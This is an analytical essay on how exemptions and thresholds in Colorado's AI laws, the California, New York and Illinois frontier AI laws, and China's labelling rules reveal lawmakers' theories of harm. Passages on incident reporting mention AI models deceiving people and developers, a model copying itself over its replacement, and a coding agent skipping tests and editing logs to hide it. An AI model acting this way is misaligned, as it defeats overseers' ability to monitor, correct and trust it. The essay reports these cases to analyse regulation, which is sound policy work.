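Colorado copied some of the other exemptions from the EU. The committee's version used three of the EU's four grounds for exempting narrow tasks, and the floor amendment kept two. The 2024 law exempts research done before a system is "placed on the market" or "put into service", which are terms from EU product law that Colorado's law does not define. It also follows the EU in not exempting tests in real-world conditions. These clauses are therefore better evidence of European lawmakers' beliefs than of Colorado lawmakers' beliefs.

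Under Colorado's 2026 law, a task no longer counts as narrow if it produces a prediction or inference about a consumer. This brings the law closer to the EU's rule that a system that profiles people can never qualify as performing a narrow task, though Colorado did not copy that rule.

### Where the facial recognition condition went

The condition on facial recognition appeared twice in the 2024 law, once in the list and once in a separate clause that protected companies' ability to prevent fraud, identity theft and other illegal activity "by any means other than the use of facial recognition technology". Unlike the list, this clause could change what the law required of a company. A bank could rely on it to block an account because of odd card payments, but not to match the customer's face to a list of suspects.

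The Colorado General Assembly's committee version already contained this second clause before the list included anti-fraud tools. Whoever added them may have carried the condition over to keep the two clauses consistent, which makes it less likely that someone demanded the condition in return for that exemption. But this does not weaken the case that whoever first wrote the condition thought face matching was dangerous.

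In 2026, lawmakers moved the condition to a different exemption, for technology that companies use to comply with economic sanctions. That exemption covers facial recognition only if its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity. A bank keeps the exemption if it checks that a customer's face matches their passport, but loses it if it searches for the face in a list of sanctioned people. This theory of harm is more precise than the 2024 law's. It places the danger in searching for a stranger among many faces, which is also how the wrongly accused shoppers in Colorado's biometric law were harmed.

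The next item on the list exempts fraud prevention, including "consumer identification", and does not mention facial recognition. If a lender refuses a loan because it wrongly matched the applicant's face to a photograph of a known fraudster, it can argue that the refusal was fraud prevention and therefore exempt, whereas the 2024 law would have covered it.

Someone who worried about such errors would seem to have little reason to guard against them in sanctions checks but not in fraud checks. Lenders may have bargained for the wider exemption, or lawmakers may have relied on the biometric law. The difference could also be a drafting mistake, since the sanctions item cites a federal rule on identity theft, which is a kind of fraud. The loss of the condition is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers had stopped worrying about facial recognition.

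### Banks, insurers and small businesses

Under the 2024 law, a bank was in full compliance if a regulator examined it under rules at least as strict as Colorado's. Those rules had to require the bank to audit its AI for discrimination and reduce any it found. The clause fits a belief that banks posed the same kind of danger as other companies but that other regulators might already be supervising them.

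The 2026 law has no such clause. A lender that sends the notice federal law requires when it refuses credit need not send a second one, but only if the first contains everything Colorado requires. Banks gained more from the new exclusions for fraud prevention, sanctions checks and anti-money-laundering controls. Their exemption now depends on the activity, no longer on who supervises them.

Insurers did better in both laws. The 2024 floor amendment would have required the state's insurance rules to be as strict as the AI law, but the final text dropped that test. The 2026 law still treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's law on insurers' use of algorithms. Compliance with that law is an odd substitute, because it forbids unfair discrimination, while the new AI law mainly requires notices and explanations. Lawmakers seem to have recognized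 this mismatch, because they also let the insurance commissioner write rules on what insurers must tell consumers.

Lawmakers seem to have given small deployers relief because of the cost of compliance. Under the 2024 law, a business with fewer than fifty employees could avoid writing a risk-management programme and assessing each system's impact, but it still had to take reasonable care, give reasons for its decisions and hear appeals. If lawmakers had thought small businesses harmless, they would have had no reason to keep those duties. In 2026, they removed the programme and assessment requirements for everyone, along with the relief for small deployers.

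### From discrimination to explanation

Both laws are based on the theory that AI does harm through decisions about individuals. On this theory, a landlord's software harms an applicant when it leads to a refusal that is unfair or that the applicant cannot understand or challenge. The laws cover much the same areas, including jobs, loans and health care, although the 2026 law leaves out legal services. Both exempt technologies that seem remote from decisions in these areas.

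The 2024 law put more weight on unfairness. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Deployers had to look for such discrimination and report any they found to the attorney general. The 2026 law does not use the term or impose those duties. Its remedies depend mostly on the person who was refused reading the explanation and asking for a review.

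Discrimination is often invisible in a single case. An applicant may learn that her credit score counted against her and confirm that it is correct, but not learn that the software rejects people of her race twice as often as others. An impact assessment might have revealed that pattern.

Lawmakers still treated discrimination as a harm. The 2026 law confirms that victims can sue developers and deployers under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, and it divides liability between the two according to fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. But the AI law no longer requires companies to look for discrimination before anyone complains.

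Neither law imposes a duty concerning alignment-relevant risk, so their exemptions cannot show what lawmakers thought of it.

### The diversity clause in court

The 2024 definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of a high-risk system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The committee's version had the same wording, so the clause was not a late concession on the Senate floor.

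On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to stop the law. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, identify four grounds for the challenge: free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI called developing a model an "expressive act" and objected to having to change its training data to suit the state's views.

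The complaint also accused the state of hiding its purpose. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI argued that the law was less a ban on discrimination than an attempt to build "the State's preferred views" into AI systems. KUNC (2026), a public radio station, quotes a similar passage about "Colorado's political preferences".

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, relying on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that the law "compels discrimination" because, if companies are liable whenever their software has unequal effects on different groups, they will have to treat people differently by race or sex to even out the results. It also argued that the diversity clause "authorizes discrimination" by letting companies discriminate on purpose as long as they do so for diversity.

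Together, these accusations treat an exemption as evidence of what legislators believed. Legislators who objected to unequal treatment as such, the reasoning goes, would object to it whichever group gained. Colorado's legislators exempted treatment that increases diversity, so on this view they objected only to unequal treatment that favours the wrong groups. This resembles the courts' reasoning about underinclusive laws but goes further, because it also uses the exemption to identify a hidden purpose. The Justice Department's argument can succeed without this inference, since a court could find that the clause permits discrimination whatever legislators intended.

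Defenders of such clauses can reply that adding people to a pool is different from choosing among them. If software helps a company find engineers at colleges where it has never recruited, more people apply and nobody is rejected because of race. The neighbouring clause protects companies that test their own systems for bias, which may require sorting people by race or sex. Lawmakers may have included both clauses to reassure companies that the law would not punish them for trying to be fair. The 2024 law also left all other legal rights and claims untouched, so someone a company rejected because of race could still sue under civil rights law.

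The word "unlawful" is the biggest problem for the defence. The definition covered only treatment that was already unlawful, so lawful outreach was never algorithmic discrimination and did not need an exemption. The clause therefore either did nothing or excused something that other laws forbid. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives a clause some effect, which helps the Justice Department. The words "customer" and "participant" also help it, because a company can widen its pool of applicants by advertising, but a lender may widen its pool of customers by approving loans.

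Colorado's legislature wrote some exemptions that did nothing, such as the list of calculators and firewalls in the same law. It could easily have written the diversity clause only to reassure recruiters. The clause is good evidence that lawmakers approved of efforts to increase diversity, but much weaker evidence that they wanted to let companies select people by race.

No court is likely to settle the question now. Weiser, who had expressed reservations about the law, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause. He said in the motion that he did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement until he had finished writing rules (quoted in StateScoop, 2026). Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed to the pause on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protects companies from penalties for anything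 they do until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Under the order, xAI would make that request or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026).

The new law came less than three weeks later. It contains neither the definition nor the diversity clause, and EPIC, a privacy group, thinks this may leave the court with little or nothing to decide. Lawmakers removed the whole duty that the clause qualified, so the repeal is not an admission that the clause was indefensible. The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but Cooper and colleagues note that the old law had drawn criticism from across the political spectrum since 2024 and that lawmakers had already tried to amend it.

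The case was still open in early October. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement remained suspended and that Weiser would hold a hearing on his proposed rules on 26 October. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the lawsuit could delay the new law as well. Read literally, the new law does not repeal the old one until 1 January 2027, so the suspension may be all that has kept the old duties from applying since 30 June. The old law also remains a political target, as a federal proposal in July still singled out its ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

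### A landlord asks a chatbot

Suppose a landlord with two employees pastes a rental application into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether to accept it. The chatbot recommends rejecting it because the applicant has changed jobs often, and the landlord does so.

The 2024 law would have covered this. It exempted chatbots whose use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, but the "unless" clause would have removed the exemption because the landlord based a housing decision on the chatbot's advice. The landlord would have had to give the applicant reasons and a chance to appeal. The relief for small businesses might not have helped, because it applied only if the landlord used the system as its developer intended. A small landlord who misused a general chatbot to screen applicants could therefore have had to complete an impact assessment, while one who used software designed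 for screening would not.

The 2026 law exempts a chatbot if its use policy prohibits using its output in consequential decisions and the chatbot is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for such decisions. If the developer has written the policy and never marketed the chatbot for screening tenants, the exemption depends on whether "a person" includes a landlord who uses it for that purpose.

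If the landlord's decision to use the chatbot to choose tenants does not affect the exemption, the chatbot is outside the law, and the landlord owes the applicant no notice, explanation or review. The words "advertised" and "marketed" support this reading, since they describe what sellers do. If the decision does affect the exemption, the exemption lapses as soon as the landlord makes it. The second reading seems better, because the law uses the word "developer" in provisions that cover only developers. The first would also let landlords escape the law by breaking the chatbot's terms of use. The attorney general's rules could settle the matter.

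On either reading, the developer has no duties, because it did not offer the chatbot for this purpose. The law does not require the developer to enforce its policy, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The 2024 law required the policy to restrict what the chatbot produced, while the 2026 law requires it to restrict what people do with the product. This change fits a theory that the harm comes from the decision rather than from the chatbot's words.

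The applicant is worse off if the landlord asks only for a summary, because the 2026 law exempts tools that an individual uses solely to summarise information for human review. If the summary wrongly mentions an eviction and the landlord believes it, the applicant may never find out why the landlord said no.

### Conversations that lead to no decision

The 2024 law had one duty that did not depend on a consequential decision. Companies that offered AI systems meant to interact with consumers had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, unless it was obvious. The 2026 law, SB 26-189, dropped this duty. It does not apply when a chatbot poses as a human friend or encourages a teenager to stop eating, because the chatbot has not influenced anyone's access to a job or a home.

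HB 26-1263, a separate bill from the same legislative session, deals with conversational AI. A conversation with a chatbot can harm a person even if nobody makes a decision about them. Because Colorado's lawmakers were considering chatbots in that bill, the gap in SB 26-189 is poor evidence that they thought chatbots were harmless.

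## Thresholds and exclusions in the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws

Unlike Colorado's AI laws, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois directly address alignment-relevant risk. All three list a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But they exclude many of the developers, models and events that someone worried about this risk would want to cover.

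The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced much of its text with California's, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit.

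Because New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, the shared wording is mainly evidence of what California's lawmakers believed. In their findings, those lawmakers warned of "loss of control." New York copied ten of California's sixteen findings, including the one with this warning, but cut the words "loss of control" from it. Illinois's law has no findings.

### The computation threshold

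The laws cover only foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data, whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A chip doing a quadrillion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

The usual estimate of the total is:

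operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. A model with one trillion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (16 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

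which is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>, just over it. The EU would presume that both models have systemic risk, because its threshold is ten times lower.

Later training counts too, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If the developer of the smaller model uses another 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the laws apply. A company therefore cannot avoid the laws by splitting its training into stages. Computation used to run a finished model does not count, even if the model runs for hours to answer each question.

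In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the threshold. Someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards using little computation therefore has no duties under either law. Illinois's definition is less clear about whether it covers people who modify someone else's model.

The threshold makes sense if models become more dangerous as the amount of computation used to train them grows. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final votes, attributes most progress in AI to larger amounts of training. But it warns that, as training becomes more efficient, a model may need less computation to become capable of catastrophic harm. Suppose better methods halve the computation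 needed for some dangerous ability every year. If the ability takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, it will take 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, which is below the threshold, so the laws will not cover new models trained with that amount. The threshold is therefore more likely to cover the first model with a dangerous ability than later models that need less computation to acquire it.

This had arguably begun to happen before the law passed. The committee's examples of frontier models include R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 37 billion parameters for each one. That works out to roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. New York's original bill also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. MultiState's *New York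 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law does not.

Some dangerous systems would stay outside the laws at any scale because they are not general-purpose. The committee describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with the same computation threshold, and warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

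Convenience is a strong rival explanation for the threshold. A developer can calculate the computation before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Lawmakers would probably not have required a yearly review of whether to keep using computation if they saw it as the danger itself.

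### Revenue and universities

A frontier developer counts as "large" only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and tell the state about risks from internal use. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. But all three laws fine only large developers for failing to do so.

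The California Legislature comes close to stating its theory of harm in its findings. It wanted to watch the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The revenue threshold therefore reflects both concern about the cost to small companies and a belief that they are not yet dangerous.

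The legislative history supports this reading. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that amendments added a $100 million threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, so bargaining better explains the final figure. New York adopted the same figure in place of a test based on computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

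Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. It could easily pay someone to write a safety framework, and its model might be as hard to control as a larger company's. The law also treats a company whose sales pass $500 million in February as small until the following January.

Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, asked legislators to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. Large companies would gain if their smaller rivals had the same duties, but the business groups quoted independent experts, convened by Newsom after the veto, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build influential and risky models. Anthropic defended exemptions for smaller companies, arguing that they were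 less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

New York is the only one of the three states with a research exemption. Its law does not apply to accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, or to Empire AI, a state-backed computing project for researchers (New York State Senate, *Section 1426 Exceptions*, 2026).

New York lawmakers probably exempted universities to protect academic research and the state's own investment in it. Differences in risk do not explain the exemption well, since a model that evades control is no safer in a university laboratory. Size does not really explain it either, because New York's largest universities take in billions of dollars a year and would count as large developers if they trained a frontier model. For now, the exemption probably changes little, because universities lack the computing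 power to train models on the scale of the large companies. California's law does not exempt universities, but the state responded to that shortage by planning a public computing cluster.

### What counts as a catastrophe

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage to property, all in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

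- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition treats catastrophe as a sudden event, so it leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If a model helps thousands of criminals commit separate frauds that cost victims $2 billion in total, no single incident reaches the threshold. A fall in a company's share price, however large, does not count as damage.

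The definition has three exclusions. The first covers information from a model that people can already find in a substantially similar form. The theory is that a model is responsible only for the danger it adds. Newsom's experts had recommended looking at this "marginal risk". Applying the idea to weapons, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that a search engine might lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine scattered information and guide the person through making one of them.

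The scope of the exclusion therefore depends largely on what "substantially similar form" means. If each step of a recipe is in a different scientific paper, a developer could argue that the recipe is already public, but putting the steps in order may be the hard part. The exclusion also requires that the other source not be a foundation model. Without this requirement, each developer could excuse its chatbot's answers by pointing to a competitor's.

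Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded. States generally cannot regulate what the federal government does, and this limit on their power is enough to explain the exclusion, as with the EU's military exclusion. It is therefore weak evidence of whether state lawmakers thought federal uses of AI were safe. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies if a federal agency lawfully uses a model that then escapes its control. A developer could argue that the risk came from federal activity, while a state could reply that the escape was not something the government did.

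The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exempts nothing, because the definition already requires a material contribution. Like Colorado's list of calculators and firewalls, it is probably meant as reassurance, in this case for developers who feared being blamed for products that other companies build on their models.

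The committee lists the exclusions for public information and federal activity, and the rule on share prices, among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition concerns. This is unusually direct evidence of bargaining. Lawmakers may also have believed in the changes on their merits, since the experts had recommended the idea behind the public information exclusion three months earlier.

### Incidents that developers must report

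The definition of a critical safety incident is the same in all three laws and has four categories.

| Category | What must have happened | What developers need not report under it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | Spies copy a model and nobody is hurt |
| A catastrophic risk that comes true | Harm on the scale described above | An autonomous cyberattack does $900 million in damage |
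| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | A model escapes its developer's control and does only financial damage |
| Deception of the developer | No harm, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | A model deceives only a customer, or evades controls openly |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories require actual harm. They object that governments would want to know about a theft or a loss of control before anyone is hurt, and that officials will learn little new if developers report only disasters.

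The harm requirement also fits badly with California's stated purpose. According to the findings, reporting should help the government respond if models develop abilities that "may pose a threat to the public", which suggests that reports were meant to give early warning. An earlier version of the bill was closer to that aim, but the committee's list of concessions shows that lawmakers later limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. Because this limit was a concession, it is weak evidence that they thought near misses were unimportant.

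California kept a slightly wider definition in the law's whistleblower protections. That definition also covers a theft of weights that leads to property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. But it only helps determine which employees are protected, and does not add to what developers must report.

The fourth category comes closest to treating AI as something that might work against its developer. It applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

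The exception for evaluations has a sensible purpose, since a duty to report every deception that safety researchers deliberately provoke could discourage their work. But the category would probably have missed the committee's own examples of models evading oversight. In one test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, but it was not deceiving its developer. In another, a model due to be replaced copied itself over its successor, but researchers had designed the experiment to look for such behaviour.

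The requirement of increased catastrophic risk may be harder to meet. Suppose a coding agent skips some tests and edits the logs to hide this from the engineers who monitor it. The company might conclude that the agent was only trying to finish its task and that the episode did not make a catastrophe more likely. Arnold and Llerena, writing about a July 2026 incident that tested the definition, object that often nobody can judge whether the risk increased without more information, which incident reports are supposed to provide.

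### Reporting deadlines

Developers in New York and Illinois have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after having facts that support a reasonable belief |
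| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

In Illinois, the reporting deadline starts when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, even if its investigation is unfinished. Business groups complained that even California's 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts. But the first report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and all three laws let the developer amend it later. The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

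The gap between 72 hours and 15 days is weak evidence of lawmakers' theories of harm, because New York's deadline was already in its original bill and lawmakers kept it when they adopted most of California's text. All three states set the same deadline when lives are in immediate danger.

### Internal use

The three laws are clearer than the EU AI Act about internal deployment. A large developer's published framework must describe its approach to "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", expressly including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The California committee explained that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, and quoted the experts' warning that capable systems may learn to deceive their overseers. The clause is strong evidence that California's lawmakers took alignment-relevant risk seriously, because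 a legislature worried only about criminals misusing chatbots would have had little reason to write it.

The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that California and New York do not define "extensively", and Illinois does not either. The word could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the hours it runs or the systems it can change. A model that rewrites most of a company's code might not count as extensively used if only ten engineers use it and the measure is the number of users. The developer writes its own framework, so in practice it can choose the measure. However, the general duty to manage risks from internal use does not depend on this word, so a developer cannot ignore those risks by calling its use limited.

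Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York, unlike California, requires its regulator to agree to the alternative schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. Kwon and Casper object that states receive summaries rather than the underlying data and cannot independently verify them.

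Another weakness is that the duty covers only assessments a developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that, unless the law sets minimum standards for assessments, such a duty rewards companies for doing fewer or less thorough ones. Illinois's audits may help, because the auditor must have access to all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the audit checks whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

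The laws give the public less information than they give the state. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new model, which means making the model available to a third party. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that only employees use, or for one that it provides to outsiders mainly for testing. The testing exemption makes sense if lawmakers wanted to encourage outside testing. The exemption for internal models was a concession. The California bill once required developers to publish risk assessments for these models, but lawmakers replaced this with confidential summaries to address opponents' concerns.

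New York officials can pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's and Illinois's laws explicitly allow officials to share incident reports but do not mention sharing the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits puzzling because information about unreleased models may matter most to the federal government.

### The case for narrow laws

A legislature that feared loss of control might accept a modest law as the only one a governor would sign. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, be able to shut a model down and undergo independent audits, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she complained that the bill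 would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

Lawmakers also have a reason to start small. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says California's approach is to require transparency first, then use the resulting evidence to design later rules, without halting the development of a valuable technology. This is reasonable when nobody knows which rules would work, but it is a less convincing defence of the harm requirement, which excludes much of the evidence lawmakers would need.

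Confidentiality is a better argument for keeping some reports private than for not requiring them. An account of how a model got around its controls could help someone defeat them. The California Legislature gives a similar reason for keeping reports out of public records. The business groups worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state. States can reduce these risks by limiting who sees the reports, as all three laws require for reports on internal use.

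Another reason for states to be cautious is that Congress could preempt, or override, their laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act during a debate over preemption, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the Trump administration's continuing push to replace state AI laws with federal legislation. Similar laws in several states are harder to attack as a costly patchwork. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois built on the other two laws to create a national standard led by the states. New York also limited its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which MultiState thinks may help the law survive a claim that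 it interferes with interstate commerce.

California and New York can also let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules, an arrangement called deemed compliance. Illinois extends this to its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. That condition is good evidence that Illinois's lawmakers valued audits for their own sake, since lawmakers who only wanted to avoid a conflict with federal rules would have left it out.

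Illinois adopted a safeguard that California had dropped under pressure, but it kept California's requirement that most reportable incidents involve actual harm. Its lawmakers may have agreed with that requirement, or they may have wanted to let developers use one definition in all three states.

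## Whom China's rules on synthetic content exempt, and when a label may be left off

China normally requires a visible label on realistic AI-generated video. Article 9 of the Labelling Measures, the newest of three sets of Chinese rules on synthetic content, lets a company leave the label off if a customer asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling the video later. The company must also record who received the video.

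### Services for the public

The oldest set of rules is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), or Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using AI to generate or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. Conventus Law, a legal news site, explains that Article 16 requires providers to keep logs and to mark everything their services generate or edit, in a way that does not disturb the user. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label on content that might confuse the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face. For other content, a provider only has to give users a way to add a conspicuous label and tell them about it.

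The Interim Measures for generative AI services followed in August 2023. They do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China (国家互联网信息办公室, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). A bank can therefore give its staff a chatbot, and a laboratory can train a model, without following the Measures.

The exclusion also covers services that only foreigners are supposed to use. The Oxford China Policy Lab's study *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) gives the example of Seedance 2.0, a video generator that ByteDance offers abroad. It produces videos without a watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

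A company that resells someone else's model to the public does not qualify for the exclusion. In September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the case of a company in Jiangsu whose two websites forwarded users' questions to other companies' models. The authorities warned the company for not carrying out a security assessment, according to HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026).

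The exclusion makes sense if generative AI does harm mainly through what the Chinese public sees. Limited legal power explains it less well than it explained the EU's military exclusion. The CAC regulates the internet, but it issued the Interim Measures with six other bodies, including the ministries of science and education, which could have regulated laboratories. Support for industry is a stronger alternative explanation, since the Measures also include a promise to encourage innovation.

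### Visible and hidden labels

The Labelling Measures, which AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces in English, took effect on 1 September 2025, as did a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. The Measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are in the file's data and normally go unnoticed.

Every file of AI-generated content needs an implicit label in its metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file. The label includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Content from a service that might confuse or mislead the public also needs an explicit label.

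That second category is very broad. The standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, lists chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, music generators, tools that turn text into images or video, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. A tool that removes background noise from a recording probably needs only the implicit label, but few other examples come to mind. The list is only illustrative, though, and OCPL notes that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing.

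News, film and art have no general exemption. If other rules set labelling requirements for those fields, those rules apply and can be just as strict. Since 1 September 2026, AI-generated micro-dramas (series with very short episodes) have had to display a notice in every episode, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). The EU, by contrast, has lighter marking rules for art and satire.

The September 2024 draft of the Labelling Measures expressly excluded organisations that do not serve the public. The final text omits this exclusion, but the change probably matters little. The Measures apply only to internet services that the earlier rules cover, and the standard defines a provider as someone who offers AI generation "to the public".

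### One video from request to upload

If a film-maker asks an AI service for a ten-second clip of a flooded street, the clip would normally open with words such as "AI-generated" at the edge or in a corner of the picture for at least two seconds. The text's height must be at least 5 per cent of the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels in ordinary high-definition video.

The film-maker wants to show the clip to a client and asks for a copy without the explicit label. Under Article 9, the service may provide one if its user agreement makes clear that the film-maker must label the clip and is responsible for how it is used. The implicit label must stay in the file. The service must also keep logs for at least six months, including a record of who received the clip. The bilingual text in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* includes the requirement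 to record the recipient, but AGORA's translation leaves it out.

The film-maker then posts the clip on a video platform. Article 10 requires her to declare that AI made it and to use the platform's labelling function. Article 6 requires the platform to check for itself whether AI made the clip.

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the video | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label | The content is AI-generated ("confirmed") | 1 |
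| No implicit label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated ("possible") | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated ("suspected") | 3 |
| Nothing | None | None |

If the film-maker uploads the original file, viewers get a warning even if she declares nothing, because the platform can read the implicit label in the file's metadata. The picture itself carries no mark, as Article 9 allows, but viewers still learn that AI made it. But she can lose the metadata by accident, since OCPL explains that a screenshot, a change of format or an export from editing software can remove it. If she then declares the clip, the platform describes it only as possibly AI-generated. If she conceals its origin and the platform's detector misses it, viewers see no notice.

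Since May 2026, the CAC has also required short-video platforms to make users choose one of six tags before posting. 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, lists them as staged fiction, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion and "no label needed". CCTV tested twelve platforms and found that ten enforced the choice, while JD.com and a Baidu service let users post without a tag. The requirement makes it harder to forget the declaration that Article 9 relies on, but users can still choose the wrong tag. The CAC appears to have left Article 9 unchanged.

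### A user who can be found

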